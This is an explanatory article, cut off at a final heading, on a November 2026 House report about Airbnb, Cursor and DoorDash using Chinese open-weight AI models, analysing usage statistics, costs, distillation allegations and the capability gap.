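# The November 2026 House report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models

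## What the report is and how it was made

*Beijing's AI Playbook* is a 50-page report on American companies' use of AI models developed in China. Two Republican US House members released it on November 20, 2026: John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security. They claim that China is offering capable AI models free or very cheaply so that businesses abroad will come to depend on them. By the time the cost or danger is clear, they argue, the models will be built so deeply into American products that they will be hard to remove, as Huawei's telecom equipment was.

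That combines several separate claims. A reader can accept that Chinese models are common in American software without accepting that Beijing planned it, that the models are dangerous, or that a company would struggle to drop them.

### Open and closed models

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, which developers call weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the numbers until the model predicts the text well. Everything the model can do afterwards depends on those numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

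OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, meaning that they don't release the model files, known as weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, describes control of the weights as the basis of their business. Customers use closed models by subscription or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and receive its answers. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. They never hold the weights, and the developer can raise the price or withdraw the model.

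The developer of an open-weight model posts the model's weights for anyone to download, alter and run. The user pays for computers and electricity but often pays the developer nothing. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the report by the Indian news agency IANS, points out that a company can keep using a downloaded model after the developer changes the terms for newer versions. People often call such models "open source", though strictly an open-source model comes with more than its weights, such as the code behind it.

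A company that downloads a model can train it further on its own material, such as old customer-service conversations. This is called fine-tuning, and the original model is called the base model. The company may give the fine-tuned model a new name and build it into a new product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The chairmen worry about tracing because a derived model can go into one product after another without the customers learning which base model it came from.

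How a company accesses a model also affects where its data goes. If an American firm uses a Chinese developer's API, its customers' messages go to servers the developer controls, where Chinese law can apply to them. If the firm downloads the weights and runs them on a server in Virginia, the messages stay there unless some other part of the software sends them elsewhere. Much of the public debate about the inquiry conflated the two cases, as the chairmen did at first.

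The last term is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The two chairmen acknowledged that the technique can be legitimate when they opened their inquiry in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They object to distillation that uses fraudulent accounts and disguised connections, or that breaches the American provider's terms.

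### Two chairmen, not the House

The Committee on Homeland Security is a permanent House committee with authority over homeland security policy and the government's work in that field. The Select Committee is newer and has a narrower remit. House Resolution 5 gives it power to investigate how the United States should counter the economic, technological, security and ideological threats of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It can recommend bills but cannot move them towards a vote. Both committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but the chairmen's letters to companies in this inquiry were requests. The letters set deadlines and instructed companies to preserve relevant records.

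The report has no legal force, and its recommendations would take effect only if Congress passed a law or an agency acted under powers it already had. It is also not a finding of the whole House. The foreword is "from the Chairmen", and the official announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), names only the two chairmen as releasing it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, a story for the cybersecurity news site The Record, calls them its co-authors. The text refers throughout to what "the Committees" examined and believe, which makes the report sound more collective than the foreword and announcement suggest.

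Democrats appear to have said nothing about the report. The senior Democrats on the two committees, Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna, received copies of the letters to companies but signed none of them, and the letters directed companies' questions to the majority (Republican) staff. The report's contents page lists no minority views. Smalley, IANS and the Reuters story on the report's release quote no Democrat for or against it.

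The 2026 report came out without open Democratic support, but that is weak evidence that Democrats disagreed with it, especially given the parties' earlier cooperation. In July 2026, members of both committees and both parties took part in a war game on AI-enabled cyber threats, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The Select Committee's April 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had open Democratic support; the South Asian Herald took its account of the findings from the office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat.

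### From DeepSeek to DoorDash

That earlier report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, dealt mainly with the website and app run by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It called them "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", in a passage that CyberScoop quoted. According to HSToday's summary, the report also said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had built its model by unlawful distillation.

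A year later, on April 16, 2026, the committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on how China obtains what it needs to build advanced AI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the investigators found large-scale lawful chip purchases, smuggling of restricted chips, and industrial-scale fraud to extract capabilities from American developers. They mostly backed export controls as remedies. Neither report was mainly about American companies that build on Chinese models, a subject the new inquiry took up within two weeks.

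On April 29 Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote to Airbnb, the home-rental company, and to Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. In both letters they accused Chinese laboratories of "large-scale theft of proprietary capabilities". They told Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that firms adopting Chinese models "are importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). Moolenaar went further in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), saying that the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" and that Chinese AI companies could give their government the data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere.

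The chairmen first asked Airbnb for a list of the Chinese models it used, showing whether each one ran through an API, on Airbnb's own infrastructure or with an outside provider. Without that list, they could not know whether any Chinese company was collecting Airbnb's data. Chesky replied in May, in remarks carried by ArcaMax, that "an open-source model does not have access to data". This is too sweeping, since a model that answers guests has to process what they write, but he had a good point about whether those messages go to Alibaba. By November, according to IANS, the committees accepted that a company that keeps the models on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China.

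The July 31 letter to DoorDash, the food delivery company, reads quite differently from the April letters (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). In it, the chairmen recognize that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cost less, can be customized and reduce reliance on a few closed providers. They add that running the weights on infrastructure a company chooses itself may reduce some risks to data. They also make a distinction about distillation that was missing from the April letters. Proof that a developer copied an American model "would not, on its own, establish" that the developer's model contains malicious code or any other technical defect, but it would be a reason to look harder at the developer.

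The chairmen have not explained the change. In their July update they described "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere, so they had probably learned much about how the companies ran the models. They also knew of resistance from industry. Footnotes to the DoorDash letter cite two POLITICO stories from that month, one on large technology companies defending open-weight models and one on startup founders urging President Trump not to cut off access to Chinese ones.

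The two committees worded the new position differently. In the letter as posted, the chairmen say that federal policy should "scrutinize" American companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the same sentence with the word "reduce" instead. These are different policies, because a government can scrutinize a practice without trying to reduce it.

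Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash said it looked forward to engaging with the committees. The chairmen had asked for documents by August 14 and a briefing by August 21. As of August 17, neither side had said publicly whether any documents had been provided, according to ComplexDiscovery. IANS reports that all three companies eventually supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

The finished report combines the tones of April and July. The chairmen acknowledge that a cheap foreign technology "spreads because it solves real problems for real customers", and on the next page they write that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They chose a headline for the press release about China trying to get American companies "addicted".

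The report was released hours after Trump returned from meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Trump had struck a notably warm tone towards China there, while the two chairmen, both senior Republicans, were now warning him about Chinese technology. Reuters reported the contrast but did not say that the chairmen had timed the release deliberately.

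### The findings and the evidence behind them

The chairmen set out five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Firms adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as frontier models, the most capable ones available, and the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance the market demands.
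3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models, and American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
4. China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence, with state policy and capital behind it, and has begun to turn that dependence into money.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary testing may not detect.

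Judging by the contents page, the fourth finding takes up about seven pages and the first just over one. It is a little surprising that the first is so short, because the urgency of the rest depends on how widely American companies use the models. Twelve recommendations follow, in five groups that range from building an American alternative to working with allies.

In the House Committee on Homeland Security text, the chairmen describe the seven months of work that led to the findings. They received documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and briefings from the three companies, as well as classified briefings. They consulted cybersecurity executives and developers of American frontier models, and held closed roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. They also used public research and government documents, including a September 2026 advisory from the National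 Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI.

The report contains very different kinds of statements. DoorDash's count of 25 deployed Chinese model families comes from the company itself. The three agencies' conclusion that Chinese developers ran distillation campaigns is an official assessment, and some of the evidence for it may be secret. A share of downloads is a measurement. The chairmen themselves infer from Chinese policy documents and the conduct of Chinese firms that Beijing wants American companies to be dependent. They may be right, but no company document or download count could establish Beijing's intent.

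Outsiders can check only some of this. The report has a classified annex and two open ones, which cover the Chinese developer Zhipu's links with the Chinese military and state support for Chinese AI companies. No annex reproduces the companies' own papers, so readers depend on the chairmen's selection from them. The public also cannot check what people said at the roundtables. Some of those the chairmen consulted have an interest in the outcome. American frontier developers sell closed models that compete with the free Chinese ones, and they are the alleged victims of the distillation. Their interest is a reason to want their evidence made public, but not to dismiss what they say, since they are best placed to see the copying in their own records.

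The report is also limited by its choice of companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a small news site's account of roughly the first 20 pages, the committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", and in those pages they accuse none of the companies of breaking a law. All three came to the chairmen's notice because their use of Chinese models was already public. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's letter to Anysphere (2026), the chairmen recount that Airbnb's Brian Chesky had praised Qwen in an interview, a DoorDash founder had posted that his company gave simpler code-review work to a Moonshot model, and an outside developer had spotted a Chinese model's name in Cursor's traffic. These cases can show how a Chinese model gets into an American product, but they can't show how many other companies have used one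 without disclosing it.

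## How Chinese models came to run inside Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash

### From a download to a guest's screen

An American company that wants to use a Chinese open-weight model usually starts on Hugging Face, where an engineer picks a model, such as one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and downloads the weights. Alibaba normally receives no payment and signs no contract with the engineer's employer. It can see how many times the model has been downloaded, but not what anyone plans to do with it. However, in the foreword to their November report, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) mention new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

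The company then adapts the model to its own work. It might fine-tune Qwen on a few years of support conversations, using computers it owns or rents from a cloud provider. If that provider is American, Alibaba receives neither the conversations nor the rent.

After that, someone has to run the model each time a customer needs an answer, which engineers call inference. A company that hosts the model itself keeps customers' messages in-house and pays only for machines. It can instead rent computers with the model already loaded from what the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), in their April letter to Airbnb, called a "third-party inference provider". The provider then receives the messages and the fee, as a Chinese developer would if the company used the developer's own API.

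Using a model through an outside provider can still put customer data on another company's systems. The chairmen warned Airbnb about this, especially where Chinese law applies to any company in the chain. They wanted to know where the servers were for each Chinese model that Airbnb reached through an API, and in which country each company involved was incorporated. Both details matter because a server in Virginia can belong to a Chinese cloud company.

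When a guest writes that a door code doesn't work, Airbnb's software sends the message to the provider, perhaps with some booking details. Qwen generates a reply, which the guest reads in the Airbnb app, possibly without ever seeing the model's name.

Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer and had no contract with one, IANS reports. That is consistent with using downloaded weights. It also makes heavy use of a Chinese developer's own API unlikely, since developers normally charge for that. IANS and Bot Mutiny report this assurance only for those two companies. Anysphere may have paid Moonshot for its base model, or the committees may not have settled the point.

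### Airbnb: a few models, many messages

Airbnb told the committees about two uses of Qwen. One customized version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, fine-tuned by Airbnb for the purpose, summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on US-based service providers' infrastructure. The summaries are probably more for Airbnb's support staff than for its guests, who would have little reason to know that a model had summarized their call.

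These numbers come from Airbnb and count tasks rather than solved problems. PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) reports that Airbnb's AI resolves nearly 45 percent of customer inquiries. That figure covers all of Airbnb's AI, so it should not all be credited to Qwen, and a single inquiry can take several exchanges.

The chairmen and Airbnb describe the company's dependence on Qwen differently. In the April letter, the chairmen cited an October 2025 Bloomberg story and reminded Brian Chesky of his public comment that Airbnb relied on Qwen over American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap". In November 2026, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used "only a limited number" of Chinese models, all through approved US-based providers, with data and operations kept separate. AsiaOne republished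 the Reuters story as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

Both descriptions can be true. Airbnb may have changed its mix of models in the 13 months between them, and its statement doesn't define "AI activity". If Airbnb measures activity by spending, a cheap model's share will look small however many messages it answers. If it measures by tokens, its programmers' use of American coding tools could easily exceed 80,000 short support chats. A "limited number" of models can also be used very heavily, since the two known uses total about 330,000 tasks a day. The share of support exchanges that Qwen handles would be more informative than either side's wording.

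### Composer 2: a Chinese base under an American name

Airbnb uses a Chinese model to run a service, while Anysphere used one to make Composer 2, the flagship model in its coding tool, Cursor. Anysphere presented Composer 2 as its own, which was partly true, but it had started from a version of Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family. Moonshot is a Beijing firm backed by Alibaba, according to *House investigating Airbnb over Chinese AI models* (2026), a story by The Hill. Alibaba therefore has a stake in both cases, though a much less direct one in Cursor's.

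The outside developer discovered the connection by seeing the Chinese model's name in Cursor's traffic. When a program requests a model's answer from a server, the messages often include a label for the model, which someone inspecting the traffic may be able to read. The discovery was partly luck, because Anysphere could have used a neutral label. An outsider would then have had to guess from how Composer 2 behaved, which is much weaker evidence.

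The evidence for the connection has since strengthened. In its April announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP still described Composer 2 as "reportedly" built on a Moonshot model. By November, according to Bot Mutiny, the committees could cite Anysphere's own technical report as well as press coverage, so the company now gives the same account. The chairmen's remaining complaint is that the connection "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model."

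Anysphere's account is mostly missing from the November coverage. The company didn't immediately reply to The Record, and SpaceX, which has bought Anysphere, didn't immediately reply to Reuters. It's therefore hard to judge whether Anysphere meant to hide the base model or just didn't think customers would care.

A bank whose programmers worked with Cursor's Composer 2 would have been using a model derived from Kimi without having chosen to, and before the discovery it would have had little chance of finding out. Whether that bank counts as an American company using Chinese AI depends on the definition, and the choice of definition could greatly change a national count of such companies. The programs its staff wrote with Composer 2 are a separate matter, because they contain no part of the model.

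### DoorDash: 25 families and a low bar

DoorDash drew attention to itself in early July 2026, when Andy Fang, one of its founders, posted on X about the company's internal tests. *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查* (杨, 2026), a story for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Fang wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 paired with Anthropic's Fable 5 had beaten two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and had cost less. DoorDash was using a model router, software that decides which model gets each task, to send lower-level tasks to Kimi.

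DoorDash used Kimi to review its own code, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. Customers ordering food would not interact with the model. The test does not show that Kimi was better than the model it replaced, because the winning pair also had Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8, and that change alone might account for the better result.

DoorDash also told the committees about Chinese models other than Kimi. Its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had also authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving.

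That threshold gives a minimum for the total:

25 families × $5,000 = $125,000

This is less than many American companies spend on one software engineer in a year. It is only a minimum, however, and one of the 25 could have cost millions. Neither Bot Mutiny nor IANS reports an upper figure or says whether DoorDash added up the costs over a month, a year or some other period. The count also leaves out any family that cost less than $5,000.

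It isn't clear what DoorDash counted as a family. People usually treat Qwen as one family and Kimi as another. If all 25 families came from only six developers, each developer would have supplied more than four on average, so DoorDash may have counted different generations or sizes of a model separately. Another company with the same models might group them by developer and report six.

Even with an agreed definition, the number of families a company uses would be a poor measure of how heavily it uses them. A company that spent $5 million on a single family would list only one, but it would have spent forty times as much as a company that spent $5,000 on each of 25 families, the minimum implied by DoorDash's answer. Airbnb, which uses only a few models but runs 330,000 tasks a day on them, may well be a heavier user than DoorDash. DoorDash also said it could move most of its uses to other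 models almost immediately, which suggests that many of the 25 weren't very central to its work.

A DoorDash spokesperson said in a statement carried by 观察者网 that the company supports American leadership in AI and wants AI to benefit the wider US economy, not just the biggest companies. In the statement carried by 杨, DoorDash offered to discuss its safe use of American frontier models and open-weight models, but didn't make clear where the open-weight models came from. Smalley lists "taking inventory" among the three companies' uses of Chinese models, but doesn't say which company does it.

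### Why outsiders can't count the users

Fang's post was about one Chinese model, Kimi, while DoorDash's answer to the committees covered 25 model families. Without the inquiry, the public would probably still know only about Kimi. This is good evidence for the chairmen's claim that much of the use is hard to track, especially since DoorDash had been unusually open.

Vendors of most business software know who their customers are and roughly how much they buy. Companies can download model weights without buying them, so no vendor has a list of the companies that run them. According to IANS, the committees point out that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology. Airbnb's 330,000 daily tasks, for example, may add nothing to Alibaba's sales of AI models. Engineers can also try a model without asking the purchasing department, so even management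 may not know about every experiment.

Adapting a model makes its origin harder to trace. The count of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face that Luong reports can't include versions that companies keep private. The buyer of a model that several companies have adapted and renamed would have to rely on each of them to have recorded its origin and passed that record on.

This problem isn't unique to Chinese models. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), a commentary in the online national-security magazine War on the Rocks, treats the difficulty of auditing AI software as mainly a problem with the technology and secondarily one with China. That seems right. Fewer people in Washington would want to trace a renamed derivative of an open-weight model from Meta or Nvidia, but it would be just as hard to trace.

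The companies themselves often know which models they use, at least for the larger uses, but that information doesn't reach customers or the government. Running a model costs money even when the weights are free, and DoorDash was evidently able to work out which model families had passed $5,000. Anysphere knew which base model it had used.

### What the national figures count

The chairmen and others use statistics on downloads, tokens and "workloads" to show that Chinese models are common well beyond three companies. The most prominent one in the report itself is the share of downloads from the leading repository for open models. The committees say Chinese models made up 41 percent of those downloads in the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny.

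That number appears to come from Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on a news site for programmers, attributes the same 41 percent to that report, which put American models at 36.5 percent. The figures cover February 2025 to February 2026. If this is the source, the "preceding year" ended about nine months before the House report came out.

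Other researchers have counted Hugging Face downloads and reached quite different shares. A Stanford analysis puts Chinese developers' share at 17.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a preprint covering popular new models, puts it at 44.2 percent, or 2.7 billion downloads, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

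| Count | What it covers | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford analysis, via The Decoder | All downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, via daily.dev | Downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence*, via The Decoder | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |

Chinese models lead in every row, by 1.3 to 16.3 percentage points. Their share rises from 17.1 to 41 percent, but the American share also more than doubles. For growth alone to explain both increases, everyone else's share would have had to fall from about two thirds of downloads to less than a quarter, in counts whose periods overlap by six months. The researchers more likely counted different sets of models or handled models of unknown origin differently. In the *Economies of Open Intelligence* table, about a fifth of downloads fall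 under "users" or "international/online" and so aren't assigned to any country.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Airbnb could download Qwen once and use that copy for 80,000 exchanges a day, and a hosting provider could serve hundreds of companies from one copy. An automated test that downloads the model each time it runs could add thousands of downloads without serving any customers. For the same reason, the 700 million Qwen downloads that War on the Rocks cites don't represent 700 million users. Most importantly, the statistics group downloads by the country of the model's developer. A student in Jakarta and an insurer in Ohio who each download a Chinese model both add one to the Chinese total, so the 41 percent figure doesn't measure how many American companies use Chinese models.

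OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach models from many developers, records how many tokens each model processes. This is a closer measure of use than downloads, because a model processes tokens only when somebody runs it. In October 2026 the three most popular models by that measure were all Chinese, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

Still, Chinese models can take the top places in a ranking by tokens without handling most of the tokens. If three Chinese models each had 8 percent of the tokens and ten American models each had 6 percent, the Chinese models would rank first, second and third with a total of 24 percent, while the American models would have 60 percent. Token counts also don't measure value, since a model used for long, simple jobs will outrank one that a company saves for its hardest problems.

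The larger gap is that OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. If Airbnb and DoorDash don't send their requests through OpenRouter, their use of Qwen and Kimi is missing from a ranking that people cite to show how common those models are. The October ranking also doesn't separate American customers from those elsewhere.

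In the April letter to Anysphere, as quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models had "reportedly" grown from an estimated 1 percent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to an estimated 30 percent by the end of 2025. Four weeks earlier, War on the Rocks had published the same percentages for the same dates, also for "global AI workloads" but without the "reportedly". The chairmen may have taken the figures from there or from a common source. They were right to add "reportedly", since neither passage explains what a workload is or who measured it.

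It's hard to see how anyone could have measured Chinese models' share of global use directly. The big closed developers keep their detailed traffic records private, and companies that run downloaded weights don't report their use to anyone. The figure must come from a sample, quite possibly from a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which can count requests to many developers' models. In that case, the data would be too narrow to support a claim about global use. A truly global figure would include all the people and businesses in China that use Chinese models, so it could rise from 1 to 30 percent without any American firm changing its supplier.

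None of these statistics isolates American companies, so the better evidence about who uses Chinese models is still a list of named users, which includes more than the three in the report. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure, according to a spokesperson quoted in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The same story cites a September Reuters report about a US government website. The site had deployed an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

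## Why companies choose Chinese models, and what American ones offer

In their second finding, the chairmen give three reasons why American companies adopt Chinese models: low cost, freedom to customize, and near-frontier performance. The first two are advantages of any open-weight model, since a company could also download, alter and cheaply run an American one. Only the third favors Chinese developers in particular, because they make most of the best downloadable models. So the choice depends on how good a model a company needs, and whether an American developer is willing to offer one that good as a free download.

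### Why an open-weight model costs less to run

An American company that hosts Qwen pays for machines, electricity and staff, but not for training the model, because Alibaba has already paid for that. OpenAI and Anthropic need to charge enough to cover both training and running their models.

The chairmen also point to state support for Chinese developers, which may help explain the low prices of those developers' own APIs. American companies that host the models get nothing from Beijing, so state support can lower their prices only indirectly, by funding models that the developers then give away.

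The models' design matters too. Kyle Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April that Chinese developers had worked unusually hard on efficiency because US export controls and limited capital left them short of computing power. He described several techniques, two of which are easy to quantify.

In a design called a mixture of experts, the developer divides much of the model into separate parts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. A model with 1,000 billion weights might use 40 billion for any one token, and so do about 4 percent of the arithmetic needed to use them all. The host still has to keep every weight in memory, because the next token may need different parts.

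The other technique, quantization, reduces the memory a model needs. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a trillion weights take up about 2,000 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on far fewer chips. Moonshot built one version of Kimi to work at 4 bits from the start. Chan noted that very low precision can make a model worse, and that American developers and chipmakers are pursuing the same savings. Any Chinese lead in efficiency may therefore not last.

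### A support service with 80,000 exchanges a day

Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, slightly less than one a second. Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens in each exchange, including the company's instructions, the booking details and the conversation so far, and writes a 250-token reply. It would then read 160 million tokens a day and write 20 million.

This example assumes round prices rather than any company's list prices. The closed American model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. An American host charges $0.30 and $1.20 for a Chinese open-weight model, and a third more for an American open-weight model.

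| | Closed American model | Hosted Chinese open-weight model | Hosted American open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 160 million tokens | $480 | $48 | $64 |
| Writing, 20 million tokens | $300 | $24 | $32 |
| Total per day | $780 | $72 | $96 |
| Total per year | $284,700 | $26,280 | $35,040 |

The Chinese model saves about $258,000 a year compared with the closed one. That would matter to a startup, but it's a small sum for a company as large as Airbnb. The American open-weight model costs only $8,760 a year more than the Chinese one, even with the assumed markup of a third. If real prices are similar, nearly all of the saving comes from choosing an open-weight model, whether it's Chinese or American.

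A customized model can cost more than the table suggests. Hosts charge low prices per token partly because many customers share the same machines, but a company with its own version of Qwen may have to reserve machines for itself. Eight chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $384 a day, no matter how few guests wrote in. That is still about half what the closed model would cost, and the same machines could do other work, such as Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries.

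### When the cheaper model gets it wrong

The token bill leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a member of staff has to take over whenever the model fails, at a cost of $5 each time. On easy questions the two models might fail equally often, and the company would keep the whole saving of $708 a day. But 142 extra failures would be enough to wipe it out:

142 × $5 = $710

That is fewer than two in every thousand exchanges. The difference could be much larger on hard questions, such as a disputed refund involving three bookings. If the closed model failed on 10 percent of 80,000 such questions and the Chinese one failed on 15 percent, the 4,000 extra failures would cost the company $20,000 in staff, while it would save only $708 on tokens. Hard questions usually take more tokens, but even ten times as many would raise the saving to only $7,080.

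The same reasoning applies when a company chooses between two open-weight models. If the American one failed on 17 percent of the hard questions, its failures would cost $8,000 a day more than the Chinese model's, while the token bills would differ by $24. A company could therefore choose the Chinese model over a slightly worse American one even if the American model's host charged nothing.

Price alone is therefore a weak explanation for Airbnb's choice. Brian Chesky called Qwen fast and cheap, but a cheap model that often sent guests to human staff would have been a bad bargain. Airbnb presumably found that its customized versions did these jobs about as well as a more expensive model would have.

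Failures matter much less when software can detect them. A program can run tests on a piece of code, for example, and pass the job to a stronger model if the tests fail. With the prices above, a company could send all 80,000 jobs to the Chinese model and retry the 15 percent that failed on the closed one:

$72 + (15% × $780) = $189

That is less than a quarter of the $780 it would cost to send everything to the closed model. DoorDash's router similarly gives Kimi the lower-level tasks. This approach works less well for a support chat, where the first sign of failure may be an angry guest.

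Data from routing services suggest that many American developers are making this kind of choice. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), a newsletter on the legal and security site Lawfare, reports that 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Unlike the October ranking, this figure covers American requests only. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, gives a similar share for a routing service run by the American company Vercel, with 54 percent on August 25, down from a record 62 percent three days earlier. Such a quick drop suggests that a few large customers can change the figure a good deal.

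Open-weight models can process most of the tokens and still account for a small share of spending. If closed models cost ten times as much per token as open-weight models, then open-weight models with 60 percent of the tokens would account for about 13 percent of spending.

### Freedom to adapt

Fine-tuning can narrow the gap on a particular job, since a model trained on a company's past support cases may need less general ability to answer new ones. Some providers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, but the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers. A company that fine-tunes Qwen can keep its version, move it to another host and use it for years.

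Microsoft (2026) has published an industry letter that makes this case to policymakers. It argues that companies investing in AI don't want to be locked into a single provider or lose the capabilities they have built up, and that open weights let them control their data and run a model wherever they need it. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it rents computers to customers who run these models, but the argument is sound, if limited.

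The chairmen fear that open weights will make American companies dependent on China, but the companies see open weights partly as a way to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Both could be right, since a company that no longer needs OpenAI may still come to depend on Moonshot for the next version of Kimi.

### How close to the frontier

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models usually give the number of months since the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Chan told the Select Committee in April that China's top models trailed by "several months or more", and that American models had a clear lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks. Another witness at the hearing, Yusuf Mahmood, put the usual estimate at about seven months.

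The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. The essay *Build an American Third-Path for AI* quotes the institute's finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. These results support the chairmen's claim that the gap is closing, but only in cyber skills. The gap could be much larger in other areas, such as tax law.

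The chairmen go further in their foreword, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their example is a Zhipu model that an American developer judged comparable to a model from five months earlier. Five months is within the institute's range and close to six. The size of the gap has probably changed less than what a model five months behind can do.

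The gap in months can also be misleading for ordinary business use. If last spring's best closed model could already explain a cancellation policy, an open-weight model that matches it today can too, and the newest closed model adds little to a support assistant. The gap matters more to a company whose work is at the limit of what any model can do, which may be why DoorDash kept Anthropic's models alongside Kimi.

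Developers' own statements about their models are weaker evidence. When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, it claimed the model was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. Alibaba published no benchmark results with the preview, according to *Build an American Third-Path for AI*.

### Tenth place, behind six Chinese models

According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen claim that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent independent performance ranking they had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The site doesn't name the ranking or the American model, or give the ranking's date or method.

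Chinese models held six of the nine places above the best American open-weight model, which ranked tenth. If the ranking covered only open-weight models, the other three came from countries other than China and the United States, and American companies had alternatives that were neither Chinese nor closed. If it also covered closed models, some or all of the three may have been American. The United States would then have been behind in open weights but still had some of the best models overall.

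A model's rank also depends on the ranking's method. Some rankings add up scores on fixed tests, while others use people's choices between two anonymous answers, where a pleasant style may help a model more. Neither kind necessarily predicts how a model will handle refund disputes after fine-tuning. A rank also doesn't show the size of the gap between models, so the tenth model could be one point behind the fourth or twenty.

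Other sources support the general picture beyond this one ranking. In September, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The November 20 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post also described China as leading in open-weight models and the United States as lagging, and a week later Uren was still urging Washington to create a good domestic alternative. The chairmen's basic claim therefore held up going into December 2026, whatever the American model's exact rank. That rank could easily have changed since they looked, because new versions were coming out every few months.

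### What American developers release

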